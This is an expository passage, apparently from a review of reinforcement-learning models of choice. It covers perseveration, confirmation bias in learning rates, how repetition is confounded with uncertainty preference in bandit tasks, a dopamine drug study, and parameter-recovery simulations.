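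### The last choice or a run of choices

The bonus in the choice rule goes only to the option chosen on the previous trial. Many researchers replace it with a choice trace, which builds up when a person repeats an option and fades when they choose something else. After every trial, each option's trace C changes by

C ← C + τ(choice − C)

where "choice" is 1 for the option just chosen and 0 for the others. This is the delta rule with choices in place of payoffs, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old choices lose their influence. In the choice rule, ρC takes the place of ρI. The table follows two traces that start at zero, with τ at 0.3.

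| Choices so far | Trace of A | Trace of B | Favoured by the trace | Favoured by a one-trial bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | A | A |
| A five times | 0.83 | 0 | A | A |
| A five times, then B | 0.58 | 0.30 | A | B |
| A five times, then B twice | 0.41 | 0.51 | B | B |

Suppose one unit of trace adds 1.5 to the log-odds and the machines are otherwise equal. After five choices of A and one of B, the person has a 60% chance of going back to A. If the model instead gave a bonus of 1.5 to only the most recent choice, that chance would be 18%.

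The one-trial bonus is the special case where τ is 1 and the trace holds only the last choice. Fitted values of ρ are not comparable between the two versions, because a single choice adds only τ to a trace that starts at zero. With τ at 0.3, a ρ of 5 has the same immediate effect as a one-trial ρ of 1.5.

In 2005, Brian Lau and Paul Glimcher predicted monkeys' choices using a regression with separate weights for past rewards and past choices. *Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3* applies the same regression to rats, with a weight for each of the last ten rewards and each of the last ten choices, and a constant for any preference between left and right. A choice trace makes the further assumption that each choice weight is 1 − τ times the weight for the following trial, which reduces the ten choice weights to two parameters.

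In *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025) compared the one-trial bonus with the trace in a two-step task. Each trial begins with a choice between two options. One leads to one pair of further options on 70% of trials and to a different pair on the rest, and the other has the reverse percentages. The person then chooses within the pair. Only this second choice is rewarded, and the rewards drift as in a restless bandit. Brands and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 39 men who played 300 trials in a laboratory, and of 100 people from an online study of 548.

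In both data sets, models with a trace for first-step choices predicted behaviour better than the same models with a one-trial bonus. A full trace raised the log-odds of repeating a choice by 1.44 in the laboratory and 1.82 online. If nothing else favoured either option, people would repeat their choice 81% of the time in the laboratory and 86% online. The estimates from all 548 online participants were similar.

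The evidence for a long memory of past choices is weaker. The group value of τ was 0.57 in the laboratory but 0.98 online, where the trace reflects little more than the last choice. The better fit online may therefore come from a minority of people with a lower τ. In both data sets, the model's simulated choices also repeated less often than the real ones.

### Habit and the cost of a complicated policy

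In 1911, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that merely performing an action makes it more likely in future, which he called the "law of exercise". Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this idea into a model in 2019. In their model, an action's habit strength grows each time a person takes it, whatever the reward, as a choice trace does. The model therefore predicts that someone who has chosen A twenty times will be slower to leave it than someone who has chosen it twice, even if both now expect the same payoff from it, whereas a one-trial bonus predicts no difference.

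The habit model describes repetition without explaining what use it is. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, derives it from a limit on memory. A policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s, where the state is whatever a person needs to know about the situation to predict the reward. A policy that calls for different behaviour in every state takes more memory than one that is always the same. Gershman measures this cost as the mutual information between states and actions:

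complexity = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / P(a)]

The sum runs over all states and actions, P(s) is how often each state occurs, and P(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. If the person behaves the same way in every state, π(a|s) equals P(a), so every logarithm is zero and the complexity is zero.

Now suppose the person earns as much as possible without exceeding some level of complexity. This is equivalent to maximising β × average reward − complexity, with a higher β when the limit is looser. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero, while keeping the probabilities in each state summing to 1, gives

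π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a) + log P(a))

where Q(s,a) is the expected reward. The result is a softmax rule with a bonus for actions that the person takes often. An action with an overall frequency of 80% has a head start of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, over one with a frequency of 20%.

Two predictions follow that the habit model does not make. First, the weight on log P(a) should be exactly 1 for everybody on the log-odds scale. Second, β reflects the person's memory limit, not exploration. People with a tighter limit should have a lower β and, because the bonus in points is log P(a) divided by β, should give up more reward to repeat their choices.

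Gershman tested the first prediction on 91 people who learned the correct response to each of three or six pictures, and on 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. When the weight was free to vary, it lay between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the first group and 96% of the second. A model with the weight fixed at 1 did best in the model comparison for both groups. However, people with simple policies earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have.

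Neither task was a bandit, and the theory doesn't carry over easily to bandits. A bandit task looks the same on every trial. If that counts as a single state, every policy has zero complexity, and repeating a choice can't reduce it. To derive perseveration from the theory, a researcher would have to treat the person's changing estimates as the states. Gershman and Lai (2021), who applied the analysis to people with schizophrenia, accordingly use "perseveration" to mean behaving alike in different states regardless of reward, which is not quite what ρ measures.

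### Repeating a movement

If each machine has its own button, choosing the same machine again also means making the same movement again, and people tend to repeat movements. In *Getting stuck in a rut as an emergent feature*, adults reached a target by moving around an obstacle. When the obstacle shifted step by step in one direction, they tended to keep passing it on the side they had used before, and they responded faster than when its position varied at random.

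*Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects* reports experiments in which macaques judged visual displays. Earlier choices influenced later ones when each answer always required the same movement, but this influence nearly disappeared when the movement varied. The experiments therefore link the effects of past choices to movement, but they don't explain repetition, because these monkeys tended to alternate after rewarded choices.

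A lasting preference for one side differs from perseveration, but the perseveration parameter may capture it if the model has no term for side preference. An animal that goes left on 80% of trials, whatever it did before, will repeat its last choice 68% of the time. The model of rats' choices in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* therefore has separate terms for recent choices and a constant side bias.

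Moving the options around removes both problems. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira displayed each symbol equally often on the left and on the right, and mixed trials with four different pairs of symbols. Repeating a key press would not consistently select the same symbol, yet participants still perseverated in their choice of symbols. Repeated key presses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Repeated movement probably contributes in other tasks, because the best of 72 models of human choice in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* included an effect of previous actions regardless of the state in which the person took them.

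### Repetition from a wrong learning model

A person with no tendency to repeat can also have a positive ρ if the researcher has misjudged how they learn. Suppose someone estimates each machine's payoff by averaging its past payoffs. Machine A has paid an average of 60 over 20 plays, and they expect 57 from B. A now pays 30, which lowers its average only to 58.6, so they still prefer A. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 would lower A from 60 to 51, below B. The model would then need a ρ of about 7.6 points to favour A as much as the person does. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list several other processes that can keep people with the same option, including random errors in learning, a growing liking for whatever one has chosen, and lowering the estimate of the unchosen option whenever the chosen one does well.

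Past choices contain information about past rewards, because people choose options that have given high rewards. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) simulated learners in a four-option restless bandit. In one condition, they took the option with the highest learned value on 90% of trials and picked at random on the rest, with no bonus for repeating. A language model trained on the choices alone gave the learners' next choice a typical probability of 62%, compared with 25% for guessing. With the rewards included, this rose only to 68%. If a model's learning rule tracks value poorly, a term for past choices can partly compensate, and ρ will then be positive even if the learner has no tendency to repeat choices.

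How often this happens in people depends on how wrong the usual learning rules are. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that a few gradually updated variables both summarise past rewards and determine choices. If ρ is an artefact of a wrong learning rule, it should shrink as the learning model improves. Researchers have tested this prediction most thoroughly for one improvement.

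### Unequal learning rates

The delta rule uses the same learning rate whether a payoff is better or worse than expected. Suppose a person instead moves their estimate by 0.5 of the prediction error when the payoff is better and by 0.2 when it is worse. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and all estimates start at zero. The table compares this person's estimate for A with that of someone who uses 0.35 in both cases.

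| Payoffs from A | Rates of 0.5 and 0.2 | Rate of 0.35 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Win, then loss | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Loss, then win | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Long-run average, half wins | 0.43 | 0 |

A is worth nothing on average, but the person with unequal learning rates comes to overvalue it. If they haven't tried B, its estimate is still zero, so they stay with A. They repeat their choices because of what they have learned, but an inflated estimate of A affects those choices in much the same way as a bonus for choosing it.

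In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues studied both ordinary feedback and feedback that also revealed the payoff of the option not chosen. People learned more from payoffs that were better than expected for the chosen option and worse than expected for the other one. They therefore gave more weight to evidence that they had chosen well, which the paper calls "confirmation bias". One of the models compared in the paper included perseveration, but it depended only on the most recent choice.

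Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 how perseveration could make learning rates appear unequal. He simulated learners who had equal learning rates for wins and losses and a tendency to repeat choices, then fitted a model that allowed unequal rates but had no term for repetition. The fitted rates were unequal because the learners often stayed with an option after a loss, and the model could reproduce this only with a low learning rate for losses.

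Sugawara and Katahira also found the reverse error. When they fitted a model that had only perseveration to simulated learners with unequal learning rates, they estimated a spurious tendency to repeat choices. A hybrid model with unequal rates and a choice trace recovered the right explanation in both cases. They then ran an online experiment in which 143 people chose between pairs of symbols, with 192 trials for each of the two kinds of feedback. Each symbol's payoff was a gain or loss of 10 points, and in one pair the better symbol became the worse one halfway through.

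When people saw only the payoff of the option they chose, the model without perseveration showed a clear bias towards learning more from better-than-expected payoffs than from worse ones. Adding a bonus for repeating the last choice reduced the bias but left it significant (p = 0.03). With a trace of earlier choices instead, the bias was no longer significant (p = 0.59). The pattern was the same when people saw both payoffs. The one-trial bonus leaves out the effect of choices before the last one, so the fitted learning rates account for that effect instead.

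Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed the data of Palminteri and colleagues, from 20 people per experiment. For ordinary feedback, the bias again disappeared when the model included a choice trace. For full feedback it shrank, but the overall pattern of confirmation bias remained significant (p = 0.03), so the data don't fully support calling it an artefact. In an older experiment by Yael Niv and colleagues, 16 people had learned more from bad surprises than from good ones. Adding the trace did not remove that difference, and perseveration was close to zero. The task included forced choices and options that differed in risk, either of which might explain why the result differed.

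### Where the dispute stands

Stefano Palminteri replied with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), of nine experiments with 363 people in total, including Sugawara and Katahira's experiment. Adding a choice trace significantly reduced the bias, but the bias remained when he combined the experiments and was significant in most of them individually.

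That conclusion relies on the hybrid model dividing repetition correctly between its two causes, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that it does not. They took ten experiments from the same four papers and fitted each person's choices with a model that had equal learning rates and a choice trace. From each fit they simulated 1,001 sets of choices, so the simulated learners had no confirmation bias. When they fitted the hybrid model to these choices, a confirmation bias nevertheless appeared in nearly every experiment, and perseveration was underestimated. When the simulated learners had a real bias and no perseveration, the hybrid fits did not produce a spurious ρ.

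The fitting method caused part of the problem. The earlier studies assumed before fitting that the weight on the trace was probably close to zero. This lowered the estimated weight, so the fitted learning rates partly reflected repetition. Without this assumption the false bias was smaller, but in simulations of one common design it took about 7,000 trials to disappear, and the ten experiments had between 96 and 720 trials per person.

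Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in each experiment with the false bias in their simulations, instead of with zero. Five of the ten experiments passed this test when they measured the bias as the difference between the two learning rates, and four when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Only three passed on both measures. Across all ten experiments together, the bias was larger than perseveration could explain on either measure (p < 0.001).

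A test that doesn't depend on a learning model would be more convincing, and Katahira had proposed one. If the learning rate is 0.5 after wins and 0.2 after losses, a new win halves the influence of the payoff before it, while a new loss leaves 80% of that influence. The effect of an earlier payoff should therefore depend on whether the latest one was a win or a loss. Sugawara and Katahira found no sign of this in their experiment. Vidal-Perez and colleagues have since shown that, in some designs, perseveration produces the same pattern in learners with equal rates. This casts doubt on positive results from the test more than on negative ones.

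Other evidence is indirect. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* found the bias after free choices but not forced ones, and found it equally whether people chose by pressing a button or by not pressing it. This rules out a simple motor explanation, but a choice trace that counted only a person's own decisions might produce the same result. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) evolved simulated learners in various environments. Learning more from good surprises was stable in many of them, while gradual perseveration emerged less reliably. But a bias can be useful without being the reason people repeat choices, and perseveration might have other benefits that the simulations didn't include.

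People probably both perseverate and show confirmation bias, but the size of each effect is uncertain, especially for individuals. A ρ from a model with equal learning rates may include some confirmation bias, and one from the hybrid model is probably too low. Vidal-Perez and colleagues have designed a task that could separate the two effects more cleanly. People first learn about two good options and two bad ones, always choosing between a good and a bad one and seeing both payoffs. One option of each kind has more variable payoffs. Afterwards, people choose between the two good options and between the two bad ones, without feedback. Confirmation bias would make them prefer the more variable good option, because they have overweighted its best payoffs, and the less variable bad one. Perseveration would produce no preference, because they have chosen the options in each new pair about equally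 often.

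## How repetition and uncertainty preference are mistaken for each other

A positive perseveration parameter ρ and a negative uncertainty bonus φ predict similar choices, because the option a person chose last is usually the least uncertain. When a model contains only one of the two parameters, that parameter's fitted value partly reflects the tendency the other would measure.

### The algebra of the confusion

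Suppose a person chose A last and is now deciding between A and B. Write g for the gap in uncertainty, σ_B − σ_A. The log-odds of staying with A are

log[P(A) / P(B)] = β[(μ_A − μ_B) + ρ − φg]

If σ is 4 for A and 8 for B, the gap g is 4. A person with a ρ of 4 and a φ of 0 gives A a 4-point advantage on top of any difference in expected value. A person with a ρ of 0 and a φ of −1 gives A the same advantage, because B loses 4 more points than A for its uncertainty. So does a person with a ρ of 8 and a φ of 1. All three have the same choice probabilities, and no number of choices at this gap could distinguish them, because ρ and φ affect those choices only through the value of ρ − 4φ. That value is zero for someone with a ρ of 4 and a φ of 1, so a habit of repeating and a liking for uncertainty can cancel out.

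The uncertainty bonus and the perseveration parameter, ρ, can be separated only if the gap in uncertainty between the machines varies. It does in a restless bandit, because a machine's uncertainty, σ, keeps growing while a person has not chosen it, whereas ρ is constant. The table shows the case of someone who keeps choosing A, assuming a β of 0.29 and equal expected values for A and B.

| Trials since B was last chosen | Gap in σ | Chance of staying if φ = −1 and ρ = 0 | Chance of staying if φ = 0 and ρ = 4 |
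|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 65% | 76% |
| 8 | 4.3 | 78% | 76% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 89% | 76% |
| 50 | 10.2 | 95% | 76% |

The person who avoids uncertainty becomes less likely to return to B the longer they leave it, while the person with the habit is as likely to return after 50 trials as after three. To see this difference, a researcher needs choices made both soon and long after a machine was last chosen. Many participants provide only one kind, because those who sample every machine every few trials never leave one for long, and those who stay with one machine for 50 trials make very few switches.

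A habit that strengthens with repetition is harder still to distinguish from avoidance of uncertainty. If a choice trace starts at zero and updates slowly (τ = 0.05), the difference between the traces of A and B reaches 34%, 64% and 92% of its maximum after 8, 20 and 50 choices of A, while the gap in σ reaches 37%, 62% and 87% of its own. The two explanations therefore make almost the same predictions during a long run on one machine. The problem may be smaller in practice, because Brands and colleagues estimated much higher values of τ in their two-step task, and a trace with those values levels off within a few choices.

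Tasks with more than two options provide another clue, because a person who leaves A must also decide where to go. Suppose they chose B until two trials ago, then tried A once, and have not touched C for 20 trials. If they expect the same payoff from B and C, a φ of −1 makes them choose B over C 87% of the time, since B is much less uncertain. The one-trial bonus ρ applies only to A and has no effect on the choice between the other two. (A choice trace would favour B, though, so this clue too is clearest when habits are short.)

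### What a missing term does to the other estimate

The participant from the earlier worked example had a φ of 1.34 and a ρ of 4.11. At a gap of 4 points, a model without ρ would need a φ of only 0.31 to give the same choice probabilities, because repetition offsets most of the bonus. At a gap of 8 points it would need a φ of 0.83, and at a gap of 2 points a φ of −0.72. The fitted value falls between these and depends on which gaps came up most often. Two people with identical parameters could therefore get different estimates of φ, even with opposite signs, just because one had reason to switch machines more often.

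Leaving out φ instead distorts ρ. At a gap of 4 points, the same participant would appear to have a ρ of −1.25, a tendency to alternate.

### The missing bonus in the first restless-bandit experiment

Daw and colleagues fitted three choice rules to 4,161 choices from 14 participants, and none of the rules had a term for repetition. Softmax described the choices much better than ε-greedy did. Adding an uncertainty bonus to softmax left the log-likelihood unchanged to one decimal place, and the fitted bonus parameter φ, which all 14 participants shared, was 0.0000076.

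A shared φ close to zero could mean that nobody cared about uncertainty, or that some people sought it and others avoided it. Daw and colleagues therefore also fitted every parameter separately for each of the 14 people. The best-fitting φ was negative for eight of them. Adding the bonus significantly improved the fit for about half of the 14. On the more lenient tests it helped eight people, four of whom had a negative φ. But φ differed significantly from zero in only one person when judged by its standard error, and this disagreement between the tests is a reason for caution.

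Daw and colleagues suspected that the bonus reflected a correlation between successive choices and had little to do with exploration. The algebra supports them, since a habit of repeating choices would make φ negative. The fast drift in their fitted model would also have kept the estimate small, because it makes the gaps in σ so large that a habit worth 4 points would appear as a φ between −0.2 and zero.

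They also measured how many exploratory choices the bonus could explain. For each choice of a machine that did not have the highest expected value, they checked whether that machine had the highest total after adding the person's uncertainty bonus. In 89.9% of these choices it did not, so the model still needed softmax noise to account for them. This percentage ranged from 78% to 100% across people.

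Any error in φ carries over into this percentage, so it may not be the true share of exploration that is random. Adding a repetition term, ρ, might not lower the percentage. Suppose someone leaves the last machine for one that is 4 points worse and 7 points more uncertain. With a φ of 0.16 and no ρ, the new machine's score is 2.9 points below the old one's. With a φ of 0.95 and a ρ of 4, it is still 1.4 points below, because the old machine's repetition bonus partly offsets the new machine's larger uncertainty bonus.

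Daw and colleagues controlled for habit in their analysis of the brain scans, but not in their choice model. The scan analysis accounted for whether the person had switched, how long the preceding run had been and how often the person had recently chosen the same machine. With these controls, activity in the frontopolar cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, was still associated with exploration.

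### Adding perseveration to the model

Chakroun and colleagues repeated the task with a larger sample and included both terms in the choice rule. They recruited only men, because female sex hormones may affect dopamine signalling, and 31 of the 34 completed the study. Each played 300 trials on each of three days, a week apart, after taking L-dopa, haloperidol or a placebo. The brain converts L-dopa into dopamine, and haloperidol blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The study was double-blind, and participants guessed which drug they had taken no better than chance. By the sixth trial they chose the best machine about half the time, and over the whole task on 68% of trials.

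Chakroun and colleagues compared how well eight models, which used four choice rules, predicted sessions left out of the fitting. The first rule had only the inverse temperature β, the second added the uncertainty bonus φ, the third added the perseveration parameter ρ as well, and the fourth also let randomness depend on total uncertainty. The Kalman filter with β, φ and ρ predicted best in all three drug conditions. It gave the observed choices a typical probability of 55.0%, compared with 54.9% when the term for total uncertainty was added and 25% for guessing. They also report that a model with separate terms for directed exploration and perseveration gave the best account of Daw and colleagues' original data.

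The effect on φ was large. In the placebo sessions, the group average was 0.16 without ρ in the model and 0.95 with it.

| φ under placebo | Model without ρ | Model with ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| People with a negative estimate | 13 of 31 | 6 of 31 |

Individuals' estimates rose by 0.79 on average, about what the algebra predicts for someone with a ρ of 4 and a typical gap of 5 points. A researcher using the smaller model would have concluded that people are nearly indifferent to uncertainty and that many avoid it. With the larger model, the same choices suggest that most people would give up almost a point of expected payoff for each extra point of σ.

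However, the two sets of individual estimates correlated at 0.90, so people who seemed to like uncertainty more than others in one model mostly did so in the other. At least in this sample, omitting ρ therefore distorted the conclusion about people in general more than it distorted comparisons between them. The ranking could change too in a sample whose members differed more in how much they perseverate.

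Every rule with ρ also had φ, so the model comparison shows that perseveration improves predictions when the model already has an uncertainty bonus. It does not test whether the bonus improves predictions when the model already has perseveration. The evidence for the bonus is that its estimate is well above zero. Brands and colleagues made the missing comparison for a two-step task in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task*. The bonus was reliably positive in nearly all their models, yet adding it did not always clearly improve predictions, so a positive estimate alone does not show that the bonus helps predict choices.

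The estimate of 0.95 also depends on how well the repetition term captures people's habits. Chakroun and colleagues used the one-trial bonus. If habits last longer than that, people will keep returning to machines they left a few trials ago. In the model, this will look like avoidance of uncertainty, so φ will still be too low. If the Kalman filter misestimates what people have learned and this makes ρ too high, φ may be too high as well.

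### L-dopa and directed exploration

L-dopa reduced directed exploration, although Chakroun and colleagues had expected it to increase both random and directed exploration. The group average of φ was lower under L-dopa than under placebo (90% interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.69) and haloperidol (0.10 to 0.70). They found no effect of L-dopa on β or ρ, and haloperidol did not change the average of any parameter. The dose of haloperidol was low, and low doses can increase dopamine release in some people while blocking its effects in others.

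The probability that φ was lower under L-dopa than under placebo was 97.5%. A 95% interval with equal tails would have had one end almost exactly at zero, so the evidence for the effect is weaker than the 90% interval suggests. But when Chakroun and colleagues refitted the model during review, this time representing each drug's effect as a shift from the person's own placebo value, they found drug effects of similar size and direction.

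A simpler count of choices gave a consistent result. Chakroun and colleagues classed a choice as exploitation if the chosen machine had the highest expected value, as directed exploration if it did not but was the most uncertain machine, and as random exploration otherwise. Compared with placebo, L-dopa reduced directed exploration by 2.8 percentage points, which is eight or nine choices in a session of 300, but did not noticeably affect random exploration. Across 47 people, including 16 from a pilot study, the percentage of directed exploration had a correlation of 0.64 with φ and only 0.09 with ρ.

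L-dopa could also have made people return less often to neglected machines by strengthening their habit of repeating choices. But a stronger habit should also have reduced overall switching and random exploration. The percentage of switches did not differ significantly between the drugs, and random exploration did not clearly fall. With 31 people, these results don't exclude a small change in habit, but together they make it unlikely that habit explains the whole effect.

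An effect of L-dopa on learning is harder to rule out. Chakroun and colleagues fixed the Kalman filter's parameters, so if the drug changed how people learned from payoffs, the effect could appear only in β, φ or ρ. They suggest that L-dopa may have strengthened the pull of immediate rewards, and exploitation increased slightly (p = 0.065).

None of the planned comparisons of the brain scans showed a drug effect on activity during exploration. In an unplanned analysis, activity in the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex followed total uncertainty less closely under L-dopa. The paper's reviewers objected that an uncertainty bonus depends on relative uncertainty, so a weaker response to total uncertainty would not directly explain a lower φ.

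### A task that breaks the link between value and uncertainty

Another approach is to change the task so that value, uncertainty and repetition no longer vary together. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* (2024) took this approach and analysed choices from 56 people, who played 12 blocks of 96 trials over two days.

Each of the two options had an average payoff of 30, 50 or 70 points, which jumped to another of these levels about every 24 trials without warning. Individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 10 in one half of a block and 20 in the other. The standard deviation was always the same for both options, so a preference for risk could not be mistaken for a preference for uncertainty. After every eight free choices, the player had to make four forced ones. In some sets, the player had to sample each option twice, and in others, one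 option three times and the other once. As in the horizon task, the forced choices temporarily removed the correlation between value and uncertainty.

The NeuroSpin team modelled each choice as a decision to repeat or switch. Their model included expected value, relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and a constant preference for repeating. It also had two terms for win-stay-lose-shift, in which a person repeats a choice that gave more reward than expected and abandons one that gave less. The learning rule already raises or lowers the option's value after such a reward, so these terms capture only the reaction to the last result beyond that update.

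The full model gave people's actual choices an average probability of 71.8%. The researchers measured each term's contribution by how much this probability fell when they removed that term.

| Term removed | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 7.28 |
| Repetition | 5.72 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, main term | 0.47 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, difference between wins and losses | 0.19 |
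| Relative uncertainty | 0.11 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.07 |

Repetition mattered about fifty times as much as relative uncertainty by this measure. Its weight was 1.09 on the log-odds scale, which means repeating the previous choice 75% of the time in an average situation. That probably overstates the habit. The researchers subtracted the average from every other factor before fitting, and the option people chose last is usually the better one, so some of the 75% is likely to be ordinary exploitation.

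The average weight on relative uncertainty was slightly negative (p = 0.01), but people varied widely, with some seeking the less familiar option and others avoiding it. A model with at least one uncertainty term fitted best for 44 of the 56 participants. The weights on relative uncertainty correlated at 0.49 between the two days, compared with 0.66 for repetition, so at least part of the variation reflects real differences between people. One reviewer thought the paper overstated this stability, and another wanted a replication because the sample was small. More anxious people tended to avoid uncertainty, but the researchers tested many such correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons.

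*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) also found that people tend to repeat their last choice even when the analysis controls for relative and total uncertainty. They repeated choices faster than they switched, and their response times depended less on the difference in uncertainty when they repeated. A fast repetition that takes no longer when the alternatives are less certain looks more like habit than a judgment about uncertainty. Response times could therefore help to separate habit from uncertainty preference, although people can also decide quickly when a choice is easy.

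### Why the error can run in either direction

The NeuroSpin team write that leaving repetition and win-stay-lose-shift out of the model "inflates" the estimate for relative uncertainty. The average estimate was slightly negative in the full model, so "inflates" could equally mean that the estimate becomes more negative or that people seem keener on uncertainty than they are. In the caption to the analysis, they claim only that the average changes significantly when these terms are missing, and in the discussion they warn that the error can go both ways.

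Repetition usually makes people seem to avoid uncertainty, because the option they chose last is usually the one they know better. Lose-shift, the tendency to switch after a bad result, has the opposite effect. Suppose someone expects 60 points from A and receives 40. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.49 lowers the estimate to about 50. If the person also marks A down by 0.2 points for every point of disappointment, A loses another 4 points. If σ is 4 points higher for B than for A, an uncertainty bonus of φ = 1 would shift the choice towards B by the same amount. A switch to B would then look like a preference for uncertainty, even though the person is reacting to a bad result.

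Win-stay adds points to A after a good payoff, so it looks like caution. If people reacted equally to wins and losses, and both were equally common at every level of uncertainty, the two errors would largely cancel. But the NeuroSpin team found that a large positive surprise raised the chance of repeating a choice more than an equally large negative surprise raised the chance of switching, so the net effect favoured staying.

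Forced choices can reverse the effect of repetition on φ. In a [1 3] game of the horizon task, σ is about 3.4 points higher for the machine seen once. A habit worth 4 points therefore looks like a φ of −1.2 if the last forced choice was of the machine seen three times, and +1.2 if it was of the machine seen once. When the computer orders the four forced choices randomly, the machine seen three times comes last in three games out of four, so the habit looks like a φ of about −0.6 on average. This assumes that a forced choice creates as much of a habit as a free one, which may not be true.

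The strength of these habits also seems to depend on uncertainty. The NeuroSpin team found that people relied more on win-stay-lose-shift when total uncertainty was high or when the option they had not just chosen was the more uncertain one. *Uncertainty and reward histories have distinct effects on decisions* (2025) found a partly similar pattern in rats. They were more likely to leave the better option after a loss when uncertainty was high, but more likely to stay with it after a win when uncertainty was low. That study measured uncertainty from recent prediction errors, so the two studies may not be describing the same thing. If either pattern is common, a constant ρ cannot remove the whole effect of habit from φ.

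### Designs that separate the two

The easiest remedy is to fit ρ and φ together, which requires no new data. But when the gap in σ hardly varies, the two estimates trade off against each other and both become imprecise. The right form of the repetition term is also uncertain. A bonus for repeating only the last choice may leave part of a long-lasting habit in φ, while a slowly decaying trace of past choices may absorb a real dislike of uncertainty. Researchers can fit both versions and check whether φ keeps its sign. They can also simulate the task beforehand with known parameter values and check whether the fit recovers them.

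Forced choices between free ones make the gap vary for reasons unrelated to the person's preferences. In the NeuroSpin task, a third of all trials were forced. The benefit fades within each set of eight free choices, because people go back to the better option as soon as they can and the correlation between value and uncertainty builds up again. For this reason, one reviewer questioned how robust the separation was. Shorter sets of free choices would help, but they would increase the share of forced trials even further.

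In the horizon task, the experimenter can arrange for the machine seen once to come last in half of the [1 3] games. A habit of repeating then favours each machine equally often and largely cancels out of the average preference. However, only the first free choice of each game counts. If half of the 160 games in Zajkowski and colleagues' version are long, a player presses a button 1,200 times to produce 160 first free choices, and those from [2 2] games do not help estimate φ.

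Adding machines also helps separate φ from ρ, because which machine a person switches to depends on φ but not on a one-trial ρ. However, people then have more to keep track of and sample each machine less often. With more than two machines, Thompson sampling can also produce a preference for unfamiliar ones, which makes a positive φ harder to interpret.

A more direct method is to remove the last-chosen option from some trials. The person then has to choose between the two other machines, so a habit of repeating the last choice cannot affect the result. A habit built up over several trials still can, unless the experimenter also matches how often the person has recently chosen the two machines. These trials also interrupt the sequence of choices, so the researcher learns less about how people explore when they are free to repeat their last choice.

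Finally, researchers can ask people how sure they are. The NeuroSpin team did so at intervals, and the answers correlated with the model's confidence at 0.30 on average. The correlation was significant for 43 of the 56 people, which is evidence that most of them kept track of uncertainty. It doesn't show that uncertainty influenced their choices, and the average correlation is too weak for the model's values to replace the reports. Asking on every trial would give a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the learning model, but it would slow the task down and might make people think about uncertainty more.

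## What simulations show about recovering the parameters and their effects

Fitting software returns a value for every parameter, even when the choices contain too little information to estimate it. Researchers can't check these values for real people, because nobody knows a person's true φ or ρ. They therefore test the fitting method on simulated people, whose true values they set themselves.

In a parameter-recovery test, the researcher picks values of β, φ and ρ for each simulated person and has a computer play the task. On every trial, it calculates the choice probabilities, draws a choice from them, and updates its estimates of the options with the resulting payoff. The researcher then fits the model to these choices as if they came from a real person and compares the fitted values with the true ones. In a model-recovery test, the researcher simulates people with several models, fits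 every model to each simulated person's choices, and counts how often model comparison identifies the model that produced them.

A good fit to real choices can't replace these tests. Very different parameter values may fit equally well. For example, a fast learner with a low β can make much the same choices as a slow learner with a high one. A model may also win a comparison because the data are too sparse to support a richer model that is closer to the truth.

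### How closely the fitted values match the true ones

Danwitz and colleagues tested the full choice rule, combined with a Kalman filter, in the restless bandit with four machines. They simulated 125 people with 300 trials each. They drew the true parameter values from normal distributions that matched the placebo results of Chakroun and colleagues, and fitted each simulated person separately, without pulling the estimates towards a group average.

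| Parameter | True mean (and standard deviation) | Correlation of true and fitted values, 300 trials | Typical error, 300 trials | Correlation, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.23 (0.08) | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| φ | 0.98 (0.70) | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| ρ | 5.84 (4.20) | 0.93 | 1.7 | 0.87 |

The typical errors can be calculated from the correlations if the errors are unbiased and equally large for everyone. The results for 100 trials come from a separate simulation of 64 people.

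With 300 trials, recovery was good even for the quarter of simulated people with the lowest β, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. But most of these people had a β well above 0.01, the level at which φ becomes nearly impossible to estimate. With 100 trials, the typical error in φ roughly doubled, to about 0.5. Danwitz and colleagues had to restrict φ to between −10 and 20 and ρ to between −20 and 40 in this simulation.

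Errors of this size make real differences harder to detect. Suppose two groups differ in average φ by 0.35, half a standard deviation. If researchers could measure φ perfectly, they would need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a recovery correlation of 0.95 they would need about 70, and with 0.82 about 93. Wilson and Collins suggest estimating the chance of detection directly, by simulating both groups, fitting the model and counting how often the test finds the difference.

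Recovery also limits how well a person's estimates from two sessions can agree. The limit is lower than the recovery correlation, where Danwitz and colleagues put it, because both estimates contain errors. If the errors are independent, two estimates of an unchanged φ correlate at the square of the recovery correlation, which is 0.90 with 300 trials and 0.67 with 100.

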